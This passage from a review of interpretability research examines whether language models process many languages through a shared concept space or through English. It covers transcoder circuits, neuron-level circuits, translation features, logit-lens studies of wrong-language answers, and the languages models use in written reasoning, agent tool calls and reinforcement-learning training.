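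Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later noticed that the overlap rises with the length of the text. This could happen simply because longer texts activate more features unrelated to meaning. To check, they compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs with the last ones, which are about equally long. The last sentences usually overlapped more than the first, but in unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less. They conclude that the model builds up a fuller representation as it processes the text, though they present this as a preliminary result. That representation presumably includes the topic of the whole paragraph, so a high overlap does not show that the model represents each sentence identically in both languages.

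A feature may also be active but contribute little to the answer. In the "small" prompts, 20 of the 27 features in the multilingual groups were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after the team removed the weaker parts.

### What a replacement model can hide

The circuits were traced in the transcoder, which is an imperfect copy of Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are from those successful cases. The multilingual results therefore show that shared circuits exist in this model, but not how often it uses them.

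The method can miss a central part of the computation. In the "small" prompts, the features for opposites seem to act by changing which tokens the attention heads draw on. The method holds attention fixed, so it cannot trace this step, and the main evidence that these features matter comes from the swap.

The transcoder may also replace a route through several layers with a direct one that gives the same output, because an early feature can write straight to a late layer and training favors using few features. If the model went from a concept to an English word and then to a Chinese word, the graph might still show a direct link from the concept to the Chinese word. This weakens the best argument against literal translation in Haiku, which is that no English word appears on the path.

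Changing features in the original model is a partial safeguard. The team's procedure fixes the activations before a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the agreement there, so the check is strongest for Haiku's actual answers. Those answers changed as the graphs predicted.

### Models trained with little or no English

Haiku's shared features might depend on having a dominant language in its training mix, which is not public. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* tests this with small models trained from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. In four 12-layer models, English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text and the other languages split the rest equally. A fifth model was trained without English, on equal amounts of the other four languages.

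The study scores each transcoder feature much as LAPE scores neurons. It counts the short passages in each language on which the feature is active, then takes the entropy of the resulting shares, scaled so that a score of 1 means the feature is equally common in every language. In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle layers and fell toward the end. The model without English showed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5 and 6. A set of four-layer models trained on simple stories did not show the rise and fall, so the pattern seems to require some depth.

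A shared middle stage can therefore develop without English or any other dominant language. This is good evidence that training on several languages is enough to produce something like a concept space. The study also calls the shared space a fundamental architectural property, but that is a broad claim to base on one English-free model of 178 million parameters.

The result is weaker evidence about models trained mostly on English. As with LAPE, English features used by every language would count as shared, so the curve would look the same if the 90% model translated everything into English. The study acknowledges that such models may still align their shared space with English.

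Different patterns of sharing can also produce the same average score. A feature active equally often in French and German, and never in the other three languages, scores ln 2 / ln 5, or 0.43. A layer made up of such features would have about the same average as one in which about 43% of the features were equally active in all five languages and the rest were active in only one.

The traced circuits differed by the kind of word being predicted. When the next word was a noun, such as "seasons" after a list of the four, the middle layers had clusters of features common to all five languages. When it was a preposition, such as the one that follows "It was a piece", the circuits were largely language-specific. Schut's group found a similar split with the logit lens. The shared space seems to hold mainly the content of a sentence, while much of the grammar is language-specific.

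### How the last layers know the language

In these models, a small number of features in the last layers determine the output language. Each is active on 50–100% of the tokens in its language. The attribution graphs trace the input to these features back to early features and token embeddings.

This combines two versions of the account. Languages mostly share the features in the middle layers, but the hidden state also keeps information about which language is in use through every layer.

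To test the late features, the study zeroed one language's features and added another's, using values from translated prompts. The right word in the new language rose substantially in the ranking, but getting it to first place usually required changing more features or searching for the right intervention strength. In other work, Wong's group steered the output language with a handful of sparse features, while Qian and Scherrer could not switch the output to English with as many as 100.

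In Haiku, swapping the language worked in the first few layers instead. The smaller models also had early features for the output language after an opening quotation mark, but not consistently in other contexts. The swap may therefore work this early in Haiku partly because of the form of the prompt.

As with neurons, the dominant language had fewer of these always-on features than the others, which the study interprets as a sign that English is the default output. The study also reports that 77–89% of one language's specific features belong to another language's set. These overlap figures are harder to use because a feature counts as French, for example, only if at least half of the passages it is active on are French. It could therefore belong to two languages only if exactly half of those passages came from each.

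Not every language has equal access to a shared space. In the model trained on 90% English, the Arabic circuit for the opposite of "men" lacked a group of features linking men and women, and the model answered wrongly. Adding these features corrected the answer. The researchers tried strengths from 1 to 30 to find one that worked, so the experiment shows that the features can produce the right answer but is weaker evidence that their absence caused the error.

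All these circuits have the same limits as Haiku's. The transcoders scored 0.75 to 0.8 on a measure of how much of the traced influence runs through features rather than error terms, so a fifth to a quarter of that influence is unexplained. The study repeated the main analysis on Llama 3.2 1B, but with a much smaller dictionary relative to the model's size because memory was limited.

### Circuits made of neurons

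Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that finding circuits does not require a separately trained dictionary. They argue that earlier comparisons disadvantaged neurons by measuring the feed-forward layer's output, after the neurons' contributions had been added together. Measuring individual neurons instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller. In Llama 3.1 8B, roughly 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for "is" or "are" after a given subject.

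They also repeated the antonym test on the instruction-tuned version of that model, with six words in nine languages. For each of the 54 prompts, they kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They then looked for neurons whose contribution separated one language, word, or scale (such as temperature) from the others.

Hundreds of neurons distinguished languages, and tens distinguished words or scales. The word neurons were in the early and middle layers, and the scale neurons appeared only from the middle onward. One neuron in an early layer responded to words for "cold" in both German and Spanish. Language neurons occurred at every depth, with a large peak at the end. The strongest, in the last layer, contributed 24% of the score on Hindi prompts and nothing on the others. Even so, Arora and colleagues found no neuron that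 controls the output language by itself.

The word and scale neurons are evidence for shared concepts. Language neurons appear at every depth, as expected if language identity also affects processing throughout. They are better evidence for this than a classifier's accuracy because the method keeps only neurons with an estimated effect on the answer. However, some of them may respond to the wording of the prompt. One of the clearest English neurons has the automatic description "tokens corresponding to 'Answer'", a word that appears in the English prompt. Testing several prompt wordings per language would separate the effects of language and wording. The team did not report steering the language neurons in this test, so the neurons' role in determining the language is an estimate.

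In Llama, unlike in Haiku, no single neuron represented "opposite" across all the prompts. The method can find such a neuron where one exists. In questions about state capitals, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases. Llama may represent "opposite" across many neurons. But this method, too, holds attention fixed when it estimates contributions, so it would underestimate the contribution of neurons that work by redirecting attention, as Haiku's features for opposites seem to.

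Using neurons avoids imperfect reconstruction, because the model runs unchanged and only the estimate of each neuron's contribution relies on a simplified version of it. But interpretation becomes a problem again, because a full circuit has hundreds of neurons, many with descriptions that seem unrelated to their role.

### Translation features that recur but do little

Much of the evidence for shared features is that the same feature is active in several languages. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such features also have the same effect in each language. The paper reproduced an existing method for finding features that start a translation. The method's inventors had tried it only with English instructions and English source text.

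Their dictionaries were sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B. They searched for features in four translation settings: English to Chinese with an English instruction, Chinese to English with a Chinese instruction, and Chinese to Japanese with an instruction in either English or Chinese. To pass, a feature had to be strongly active in most examples, and zeroing it had to shift the hidden state in a consistent direction. The number of features that passed in all four settings was, by coincidence, 22 in both models.

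Nguyen and colleagues then doubled or zeroed each feature at the last token of the prompt and scored 862 new translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. One feature stood out in each model, and the table shows how much changing it moved the COMET score, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Translation and instruction | Gemma 2: doubled | Gemma 2: zeroed | Gemma 3: doubled | Gemma 3: zeroed |
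|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese, in English | +4.61 | −5.85 | +1.40 | −3.29 |
| Chinese–English, in Chinese | +2.33 | −0.49 | +1.45 | −3.49 |
| Chinese–Japanese, in Chinese | +5.22 | −3.96 | +2.23 | −3.78 |
| Chinese–Japanese, in English | +3.66 | −4.79 | +0.59 | −4.15 |

Doubling the feature raised the score in all 23 language combinations in Gemma 2 and in 22 of them in Gemma 3. The combinations also included Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese.

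The feature seems to control whether the model translates at all. When Gemma 2 was asked to translate from English into Chinese, 36% of its outputs were not in Chinese or were otherwise unusable. Doubling the feature cut this share to 22%, and zeroing the feature raised it to 53%. In one example with the feature zeroed, the model summarised a news article in English instead of translating it. Doubling the feature did not consistently help with summarisation or with finding names in a text.

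The other 21 features mostly had small or inconsistent effects in Gemma 2. The contrast is less sharp in Gemma 3, where six others also raised the score when doubled and lowered it when zeroed in all four settings, though usually by much less. Zeroing another Gemma 3 feature, in layer 12, lowered the score by 10 to 20 points. The model clearly depends on this feature, but Nguyen and colleagues do not count it as a translation switch because doubling it also lowered the score.

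A switch that works between Chinese and Japanese, with no English in the prompt, is evidence that languages share a mechanism. It does not distinguish a concept space from literal translation, because recognising a request to translate is separate from representing the sentence. The result is more relevant to interpreting overlap figures such as Haiku's, because two languages can share many active features even if few of them have a large effect individually. Nguyen's group changed one feature at a time, so they may have missed features that matter only in combination, as those in Haiku's swaps might.

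## Wrong-language answers, translation failures and written reasoning

If a model works out an answer before it chooses the words, some of its mistakes should happen after it has found the right answer. It might give the answer in the wrong language, or the answer might appear in the middle layers and never reach the output. Researchers have looked for both kinds of mistake, and have also studied the reasoning that models write out before answering, which is often in English even when the question is not.

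### Correct words that never reach the output

In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that models write poorly in less-resourced languages largely because they find the right concept but fail at the last step, expressing it in the target language.

They tested this with single words. They chose 400 English words and used Google Translate to collect translations and synonyms in 36 languages. Aya 23 8B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B then translated the words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into each language, always with an English instruction. Bafna's group used the logit lens to read the answer that each earlier layer favoured. An earlier layer's answer counted as correct if it matched a listed translation in any language except the source, but the final answer had to be in the target language. The translation loss for a word *x* is

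$$TL(x) = \max_{i<L} M'(O_i) - M(O_L)$$

Here $O_i$ is the text read from layer *i*, *L* is the final layer, and $M'$ and *M* are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The share of failures that occur at the last step is the total loss over all the words divided by the number of wrong final answers.

Suppose a model is translating 400 words into a poorly supported language. It has a correct answer at some earlier layer for 320 words but outputs a correct translation for only 100. The 220 words lost at the last step make up 73% of its 300 failures. For a well-supported language, the model might have a correct answer at an earlier layer for 340 words and translate 280 correctly. Losses at the last step would still make up 50% of its failures, but they would amount to only 60 words.

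The share exceeded half for 65% of language pairs in Aya and 78% in Llama. The table shows the average percentage for each source language.

| Source language | Aya 23 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 71.6 | 68.0 |
| Hindi | 59.6 | 58.2 |
| Telugu | 17.5 | 52.1 |

Aya's Telugu figure is low because the model often fails to interpret the Telugu word. A correct answer appeared at an earlier layer for only 25% of the Telugu words, compared with 85% of the Spanish ones.

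With German, Italian or Portuguese as the target language, the models were usually right both at an earlier layer and in their final output, but final accuracy fell sharply with Tamil or Swahili. The highest shares were 91.1% for Spanish to Marathi in Llama and 82.3% for Spanish to Catalan in Aya. In a small test with four language pairs, the shares were lower for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 than for the 8-billion-parameter model, but still high.

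These figures probably overstate the loss, especially for less-resourced languages. An earlier answer counts as correct if it is right at any of several layers and in any of 35 languages, while the final answer is checked only once, in one language. The lists of accepted translations also vary in length, averaging 9.8 words per concept in German and 12.9 in Russian, but 2.3 in Marathi and 1.4 in Catalan. A correct Catalan synonym missing from the list would count as a translation failure.

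The task also limits what can be concluded from the result about the order of steps. "Solving" a word translation means understanding the source word, so the main finding is that models often understand a Spanish word but cannot produce the Marathi one. A model that had never learned the Marathi word would fail in the same way under any version of the translate-reason-translate account. The successes are better evidence for the order, because about 92% of the correct final answers had also appeared in another language at an earlier layer.

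### English and other intermediate languages

English made up 48.5% of the correct intermediate answers in Llama and 30.7% in Aya. Most of the rest were in other well-resourced languages. When one model translated the Spanish word for "slow" into Uzbek, an earlier layer gave the Vietnamese word. During a translation from Hindi to Turkish, an intermediate layer gave the Korean word for "animal" with a Turkish plural ending.

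Literal translation into English does not predict this mixture. The mixture fits better with a concept space in which the nearest words are often English but can come from any language the model knows well. The English instruction may also have raised the share of English, but Bafna's group did not test this by trying instructions in other languages.

The mix of languages was similar whatever the target language, which also suggests a shared middle stage. But intermediate accuracy depended on the target. In Aya, it was 32.9 points lower when translating from Spanish into Amharic than into English. The target language may therefore affect how well the model processes the input. Part of the gap could come from how accuracy is measured, because an early answer in the target language also counts as correct, and Aya is much more likely to produce one in English.

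Bafna and colleagues also give a few whole-sentence examples. In one translation from French into German, the words read out at layer 27 were mostly English. "Know" appeared right after "must", as in English, and again at the end, as in German. This hints at English word order, but the method cannot show whether the model had composed an English sentence. It reads one position at a time while the model writes German, so the German output largely determines the word order.

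### Answers in the wrong language and the last layers

*LinguaMap*, from January 2026, studies correct answers given in the wrong language. Qwen 3 32B solved 72.8% of a set of French mathematics problems with French instructions, but only 31% of its answers were in French. On French multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 72.9% but answered in French less than 1% of the time. BLOOM 7.1B, by contrast, used the right language 98% of the time on questions about a passage but scored only about 4 out of 100.

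A model can therefore solve a task in the wrong language, or use the right language and still fail the task. Wrong-language answers were even more common when the instructions were in English and only the question was in another language. But answering such a prompt in English is reasonable, so the results with French instructions are better evidence of a failure.

The study also used the logit lens to find where the output language emerges. In the 64-layer Qwen model, English dominated until about layer 55, after which the target language became more likely. BLOOM never gave English a probability above 10%. The target language was strong in BLOOM's early layers, weaker in the middle and strong again after layer 20. Yet the middle-layer states for translations of the same question were very similar in BLOOM too, with cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. If that similarity reflects shared meaning, a model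 can have a shared middle stage without English words appearing there.

The study then trained only the last two layers of Qwen (three, according to an appendix) and the last layer of BLOOM. The training data were 2,500 business questions from MMLU with worked reasoning in the language of the question. The table gives Qwen's results on other material, with English instructions and questions in other languages. Each cell shows the percentage of answers in the right language, then the task score.

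| Test | Before training | Last layers trained | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 6.8 / 57.0 | 98.6 / 84.6 | 95.0 / 87.0 |
| Questions about a passage (XQuAD) | 11.0 / 52.7 | 100 / 53.5 | 100 / 51.9 |
| Knowledge (MMLU, other subjects) | 8.4 / 60.5 | 99.6 / 74.4 | 99.9 / 78.8 |

Training the last layers alone was almost as effective as training the whole model. Forcing a language's neurons on can also correct wrong-language answers, but this training raised scores as well, by 28 points in mathematics. The last layers must have learned something besides the language, perhaps how to set out a solution.

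The earlier layers stayed fixed, so their hidden states must already have contained enough information to write the answer in the language of the question. This is consistent with all three versions of the account. The experiment shows that changing the last layers is sufficient to change the output language, but not that those layers alone control it in the original model.

Two of the study's checks add little. Training randomly chosen layers reduced task scores to almost zero, so that comparison is with a model that could barely do the tasks. The study also reports that the middle-layer similarity between translated prompts stayed the same after training, and presents this as evidence that it had isolated language control. But the trained layers come after the middle layers and cannot affect how those respond to a given prompt, so the similarity could not have changed.

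### Written reasoning is not a hidden state

Many models now write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Whether these steps are in English is a separate question from whether the model's hidden states are English-like. The steps are output that has passed through the last layers, and the model reads them back as input for the next step. A model with language-neutral middle layers could write its reasoning in English because its training examples were in English, and a model could learn to reason in written Japanese even if its middle layers lean toward English.

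In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) tried to connect the languages in models' written reasoning to their internal processing. They applied the logit lens to reasoning models and sorted the decoded tokens by script. The mix of scripts closely matched the mix in the written reasoning, with a consistent lean toward the Latin alphabet. They conclude that models mix languages because of internal preferences. But a lean toward the Latin alphabet isn't necessarily a lean toward English, since French uses it too. The logit lens also shows what a model is about to write, so readings from the late layers would match the text anyway.

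The behavioural results are more informative. Reasoning about English and Chinese questions mostly stayed in the same language, while reasoning about Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese questions often included English or Chinese. Final answers were in the language of the question more often than the reasoning was. Language mixing increased with difficulty. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the entropy of the languages used, which measures mixing, rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.39 on college mathematics. Harder mathematics contains more symbols, which can confuse a language classifier, but mixing also increased on logic puzzles that involved more characters.

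One would expect this if models fell back on their strongest language when a problem was hard. But training data can explain it without any claim about the middle layers. On the logic puzzles, average entropy was 0.07 in the original Llama and 0.23 in the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which Wang's group suspect were mostly in English and Chinese.

*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) studied s1, a model fine-tuned on English reasoning. For each of the four languages examined, at least 92.5% of the sentences in its reasoning were entirely in English. In most of the other sentences, s1 quoted a phrase from the question and discussed it in English, which the study attributes to quotations in the English training examples.

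The language of the written reasoning does affect accuracy. Wang and colleagues blocked all tokens outside a chosen script while the model reasoned. On Hindi puzzles, allowing only Latin letters raised accuracy by a relative 44% to 115% in three models, while allowing only Hindi's own script gave the lowest scores. This shows that the models reason better when they write in the Latin alphabet, perhaps again because they have seen more examples of it.

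### Agents that call a translation tool

Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (August 2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, looked at English in the actions of agents, models that complete a task by calling tools. Their agents could search, calculate, translate, summarise or finish, but they only wrote the calls, and the tools never ran. The researchers measured how similar the sequences of calls were when the same task was given in different languages, but not whether the answers were right.

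The models often called the translation tool first, and about 99% of the characters in their written thoughts were plain Latin letters and symbols, even for tasks in Hindi or Tamil. To test whether translation mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues either removed the tool from four models or required them to use it first on every non-English task.

Removing it seemed to make the models more consistent across languages. But it also shortened the sequences, and short sequences are more likely to match by chance. Suppose short sequences have an average agreement of 0.80 and long ones 0.50, and 30% are short. The overall agreement is 0.59. If removing the tool lowers agreement to 0.75 and 0.45 but makes 70% of the sequences short, the overall figure rises to 0.66. Giving the new runs the original mix of lengths corrects this:

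$$0.3 \times 0.75 + 0.7 \times 0.45 = 0.54$$

The table shows the change in agreement for each model. The corrected columns give two figures, one using the original mix of lengths and one using the new mix.

| Model | Tasks begun with translation | Removed: uncorrected | Removed: corrected | Required: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 84.3% | +0.062 | −0.023 / +0.066 | −0.011 / −0.012 |
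| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.3% | +0.055 | −0.051 / +0.012 | +0.024 / +0.015 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.6% | +0.023 | −0.043 / −0.035 | +0.064 / +0.067 |
| Sarvam-M | 42.8% | +0.020 | +0.002 / +0.006 | +0.011 / +0.019 |

After the correction, only Gemma's overall agreement clearly fell without the tool. Because the two corrections give different results for Qwen and Llama, Mukherjee's group rely instead on separate results for six benchmarks. Agreement fell on four of the six in every model except Sarvam-M, where it fell on one. The group conclude that translation matters more for models that use it more.

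They also predicted that requiring translation would help most in the models that had used it least, and registered the prediction for Llama and Sarvam-M before running them. The number of benchmarks that improved followed the predicted order, with five each for Sarvam-M and Gemma, three for Llama and two for Qwen. But there is a simpler explanation, which holds whatever role English played. Starting every Hindi and Bengali task with the same action makes the two sequences more alike, and the change is largest in models that seldom started that way.

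The study presents these results as a causal test of earlier findings about hidden states. But the tools never ran, so the models never received a translation. The experiment tests how translation calls affect the similarity of plans, not whether a model needs English to solve a task.

In another test, Mukherjee and colleagues told Gemma and Sarvam-M to write their thoughts in the language of the task. For tasks in non-Latin scripts, Gemma complied 0.79% of the time and Sarvam-M 0.08%. The researchers treat this as a failed manipulation, since they could not compare English reasoning with reasoning in the task's language. The result does show that both models have a very strong habit of writing their thoughts in English. English examples of tool use in training could have produced this habit, and the required format, with English labels such as "Thought:", may have reinforced it.

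### How a reward can favour English

Reinforcement learning can push written reasoning toward English without rewarding English directly. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) trained small models on school mathematics problems translated into five languages. The model makes several attempts at each problem and earns a reward *r* for each correct answer. The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares each attempt with the others:

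$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model makes four attempts in English, three of them correct, and four in Ukrainian, one of them correct. Each correct attempt gets +1 and each wrong one −1. English totals +2 and Ukrainian −2, so the model shifts toward English.

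The table shows what happened in five cases. The last column is the share of words in the reasoning that were in the language of the problem.

| Model | Language | Accuracy (%) | Words in that language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ukrainian | 53.8 → 70.9 | 82.9 → 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Thai | 58.3 → 74.6 | 94.2 → 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8 → 39.7 | 98.8 → 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Thai | 36.6 → 68.3 | 87.2 → 8.3 |
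| OLMo 2 1B | Japanese | 7.2 → 52.6 | 86.2 → 2.3 |

OLMo 2, which was trained mainly on English, switched away from all five languages. Llama and Qwen kept Chinese and Japanese but differed on Ukrainian and Thai. Training on harder problems could also cause the switch. Qwen's reasoning on Korean problems stayed 94% Korean after training on the school problems alone, but fell to 14.5% when the training included harder ones.

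The study attributes the higher accuracy to a stronger English mode of reasoning. This can only be part of the explanation, since Llama gained almost as much in Thai as in Ukrainian while still writing mostly Thai. When its Ukrainian attempts were made less random, Llama tried English less often and kept 82% of its words in Ukrainian. Its accuracy still rose to 64.2%, an improvement about 60% as large as the original one. Adding a reward for staying in Ukrainian also prevented the switch to English, but accuracy again improved by less.

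These results fit the staged account, because a model that works in English internally would avoid some conversion errors by writing in English too. But a model with a language-neutral middle stage would also drift toward English if it had learned to write better mathematics in English, because any difference in success between the languages is enough for the reward to cause drift.

### The cost of reasoning in Japanese

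Jinnai used the same kind of training in July 2026 to move a model's reasoning away from English. Part of the reward was for reasoning in Japanese. When training started from a version of Qwen 3 8B with extra training on Japanese text, all the reasoning contained Japanese within a few hundred steps. When it started from the ordinary Qwen 3 8B, only 6 of 192 samples contained any Japanese after 15,000 steps, probably because the ordinary model almost never produced Japanese reasoning for the reward to reinforce.

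The finished model reasoned in Japanese even when the question was in English. It was competitive with the English-reasoning models on most English tests but did worse on Japanese versions of the science and mathematics tests. It also scored below the model it started from on three tests of moral and cultural judgement. On one of these, which covers everyday moral situations in Japan, it scored 86.7% and the starting model 88.3%. On Jubaku, a test of cultural bias, the scores were 85.8% and 97.9%.

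These losses may have causes other than the language of the reasoning. Most of the training tasks were in English and concerned mathematics, code or science, so the model may have lost some of its cultural judgement because little of the training involved it. Training also penalised long outputs. On one biology question that both models answered correctly, the Japanese reasoning was 1,646 characters long and Qwen's English reasoning was 11,963, though Japanese needs fewer characters to say the same thing. Measuring the effect of reasoning in Japanese fairly would require training a second model to reason in English, with the same tasks and length penalty.

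In Jinnai's logit-lens readings, the Japanese-reasoning model and its predecessor differed mainly in the last few layers, which shows how much the language a model writes in can differ from the language decoded from its hidden states. But comparing only English with non-English tokens may miss changes in the earlier layers. When Jinnai looked at individual tokens, the new model's seemed to be mostly Japanese from the early layers, while the predecessor's included many Chinese ones.
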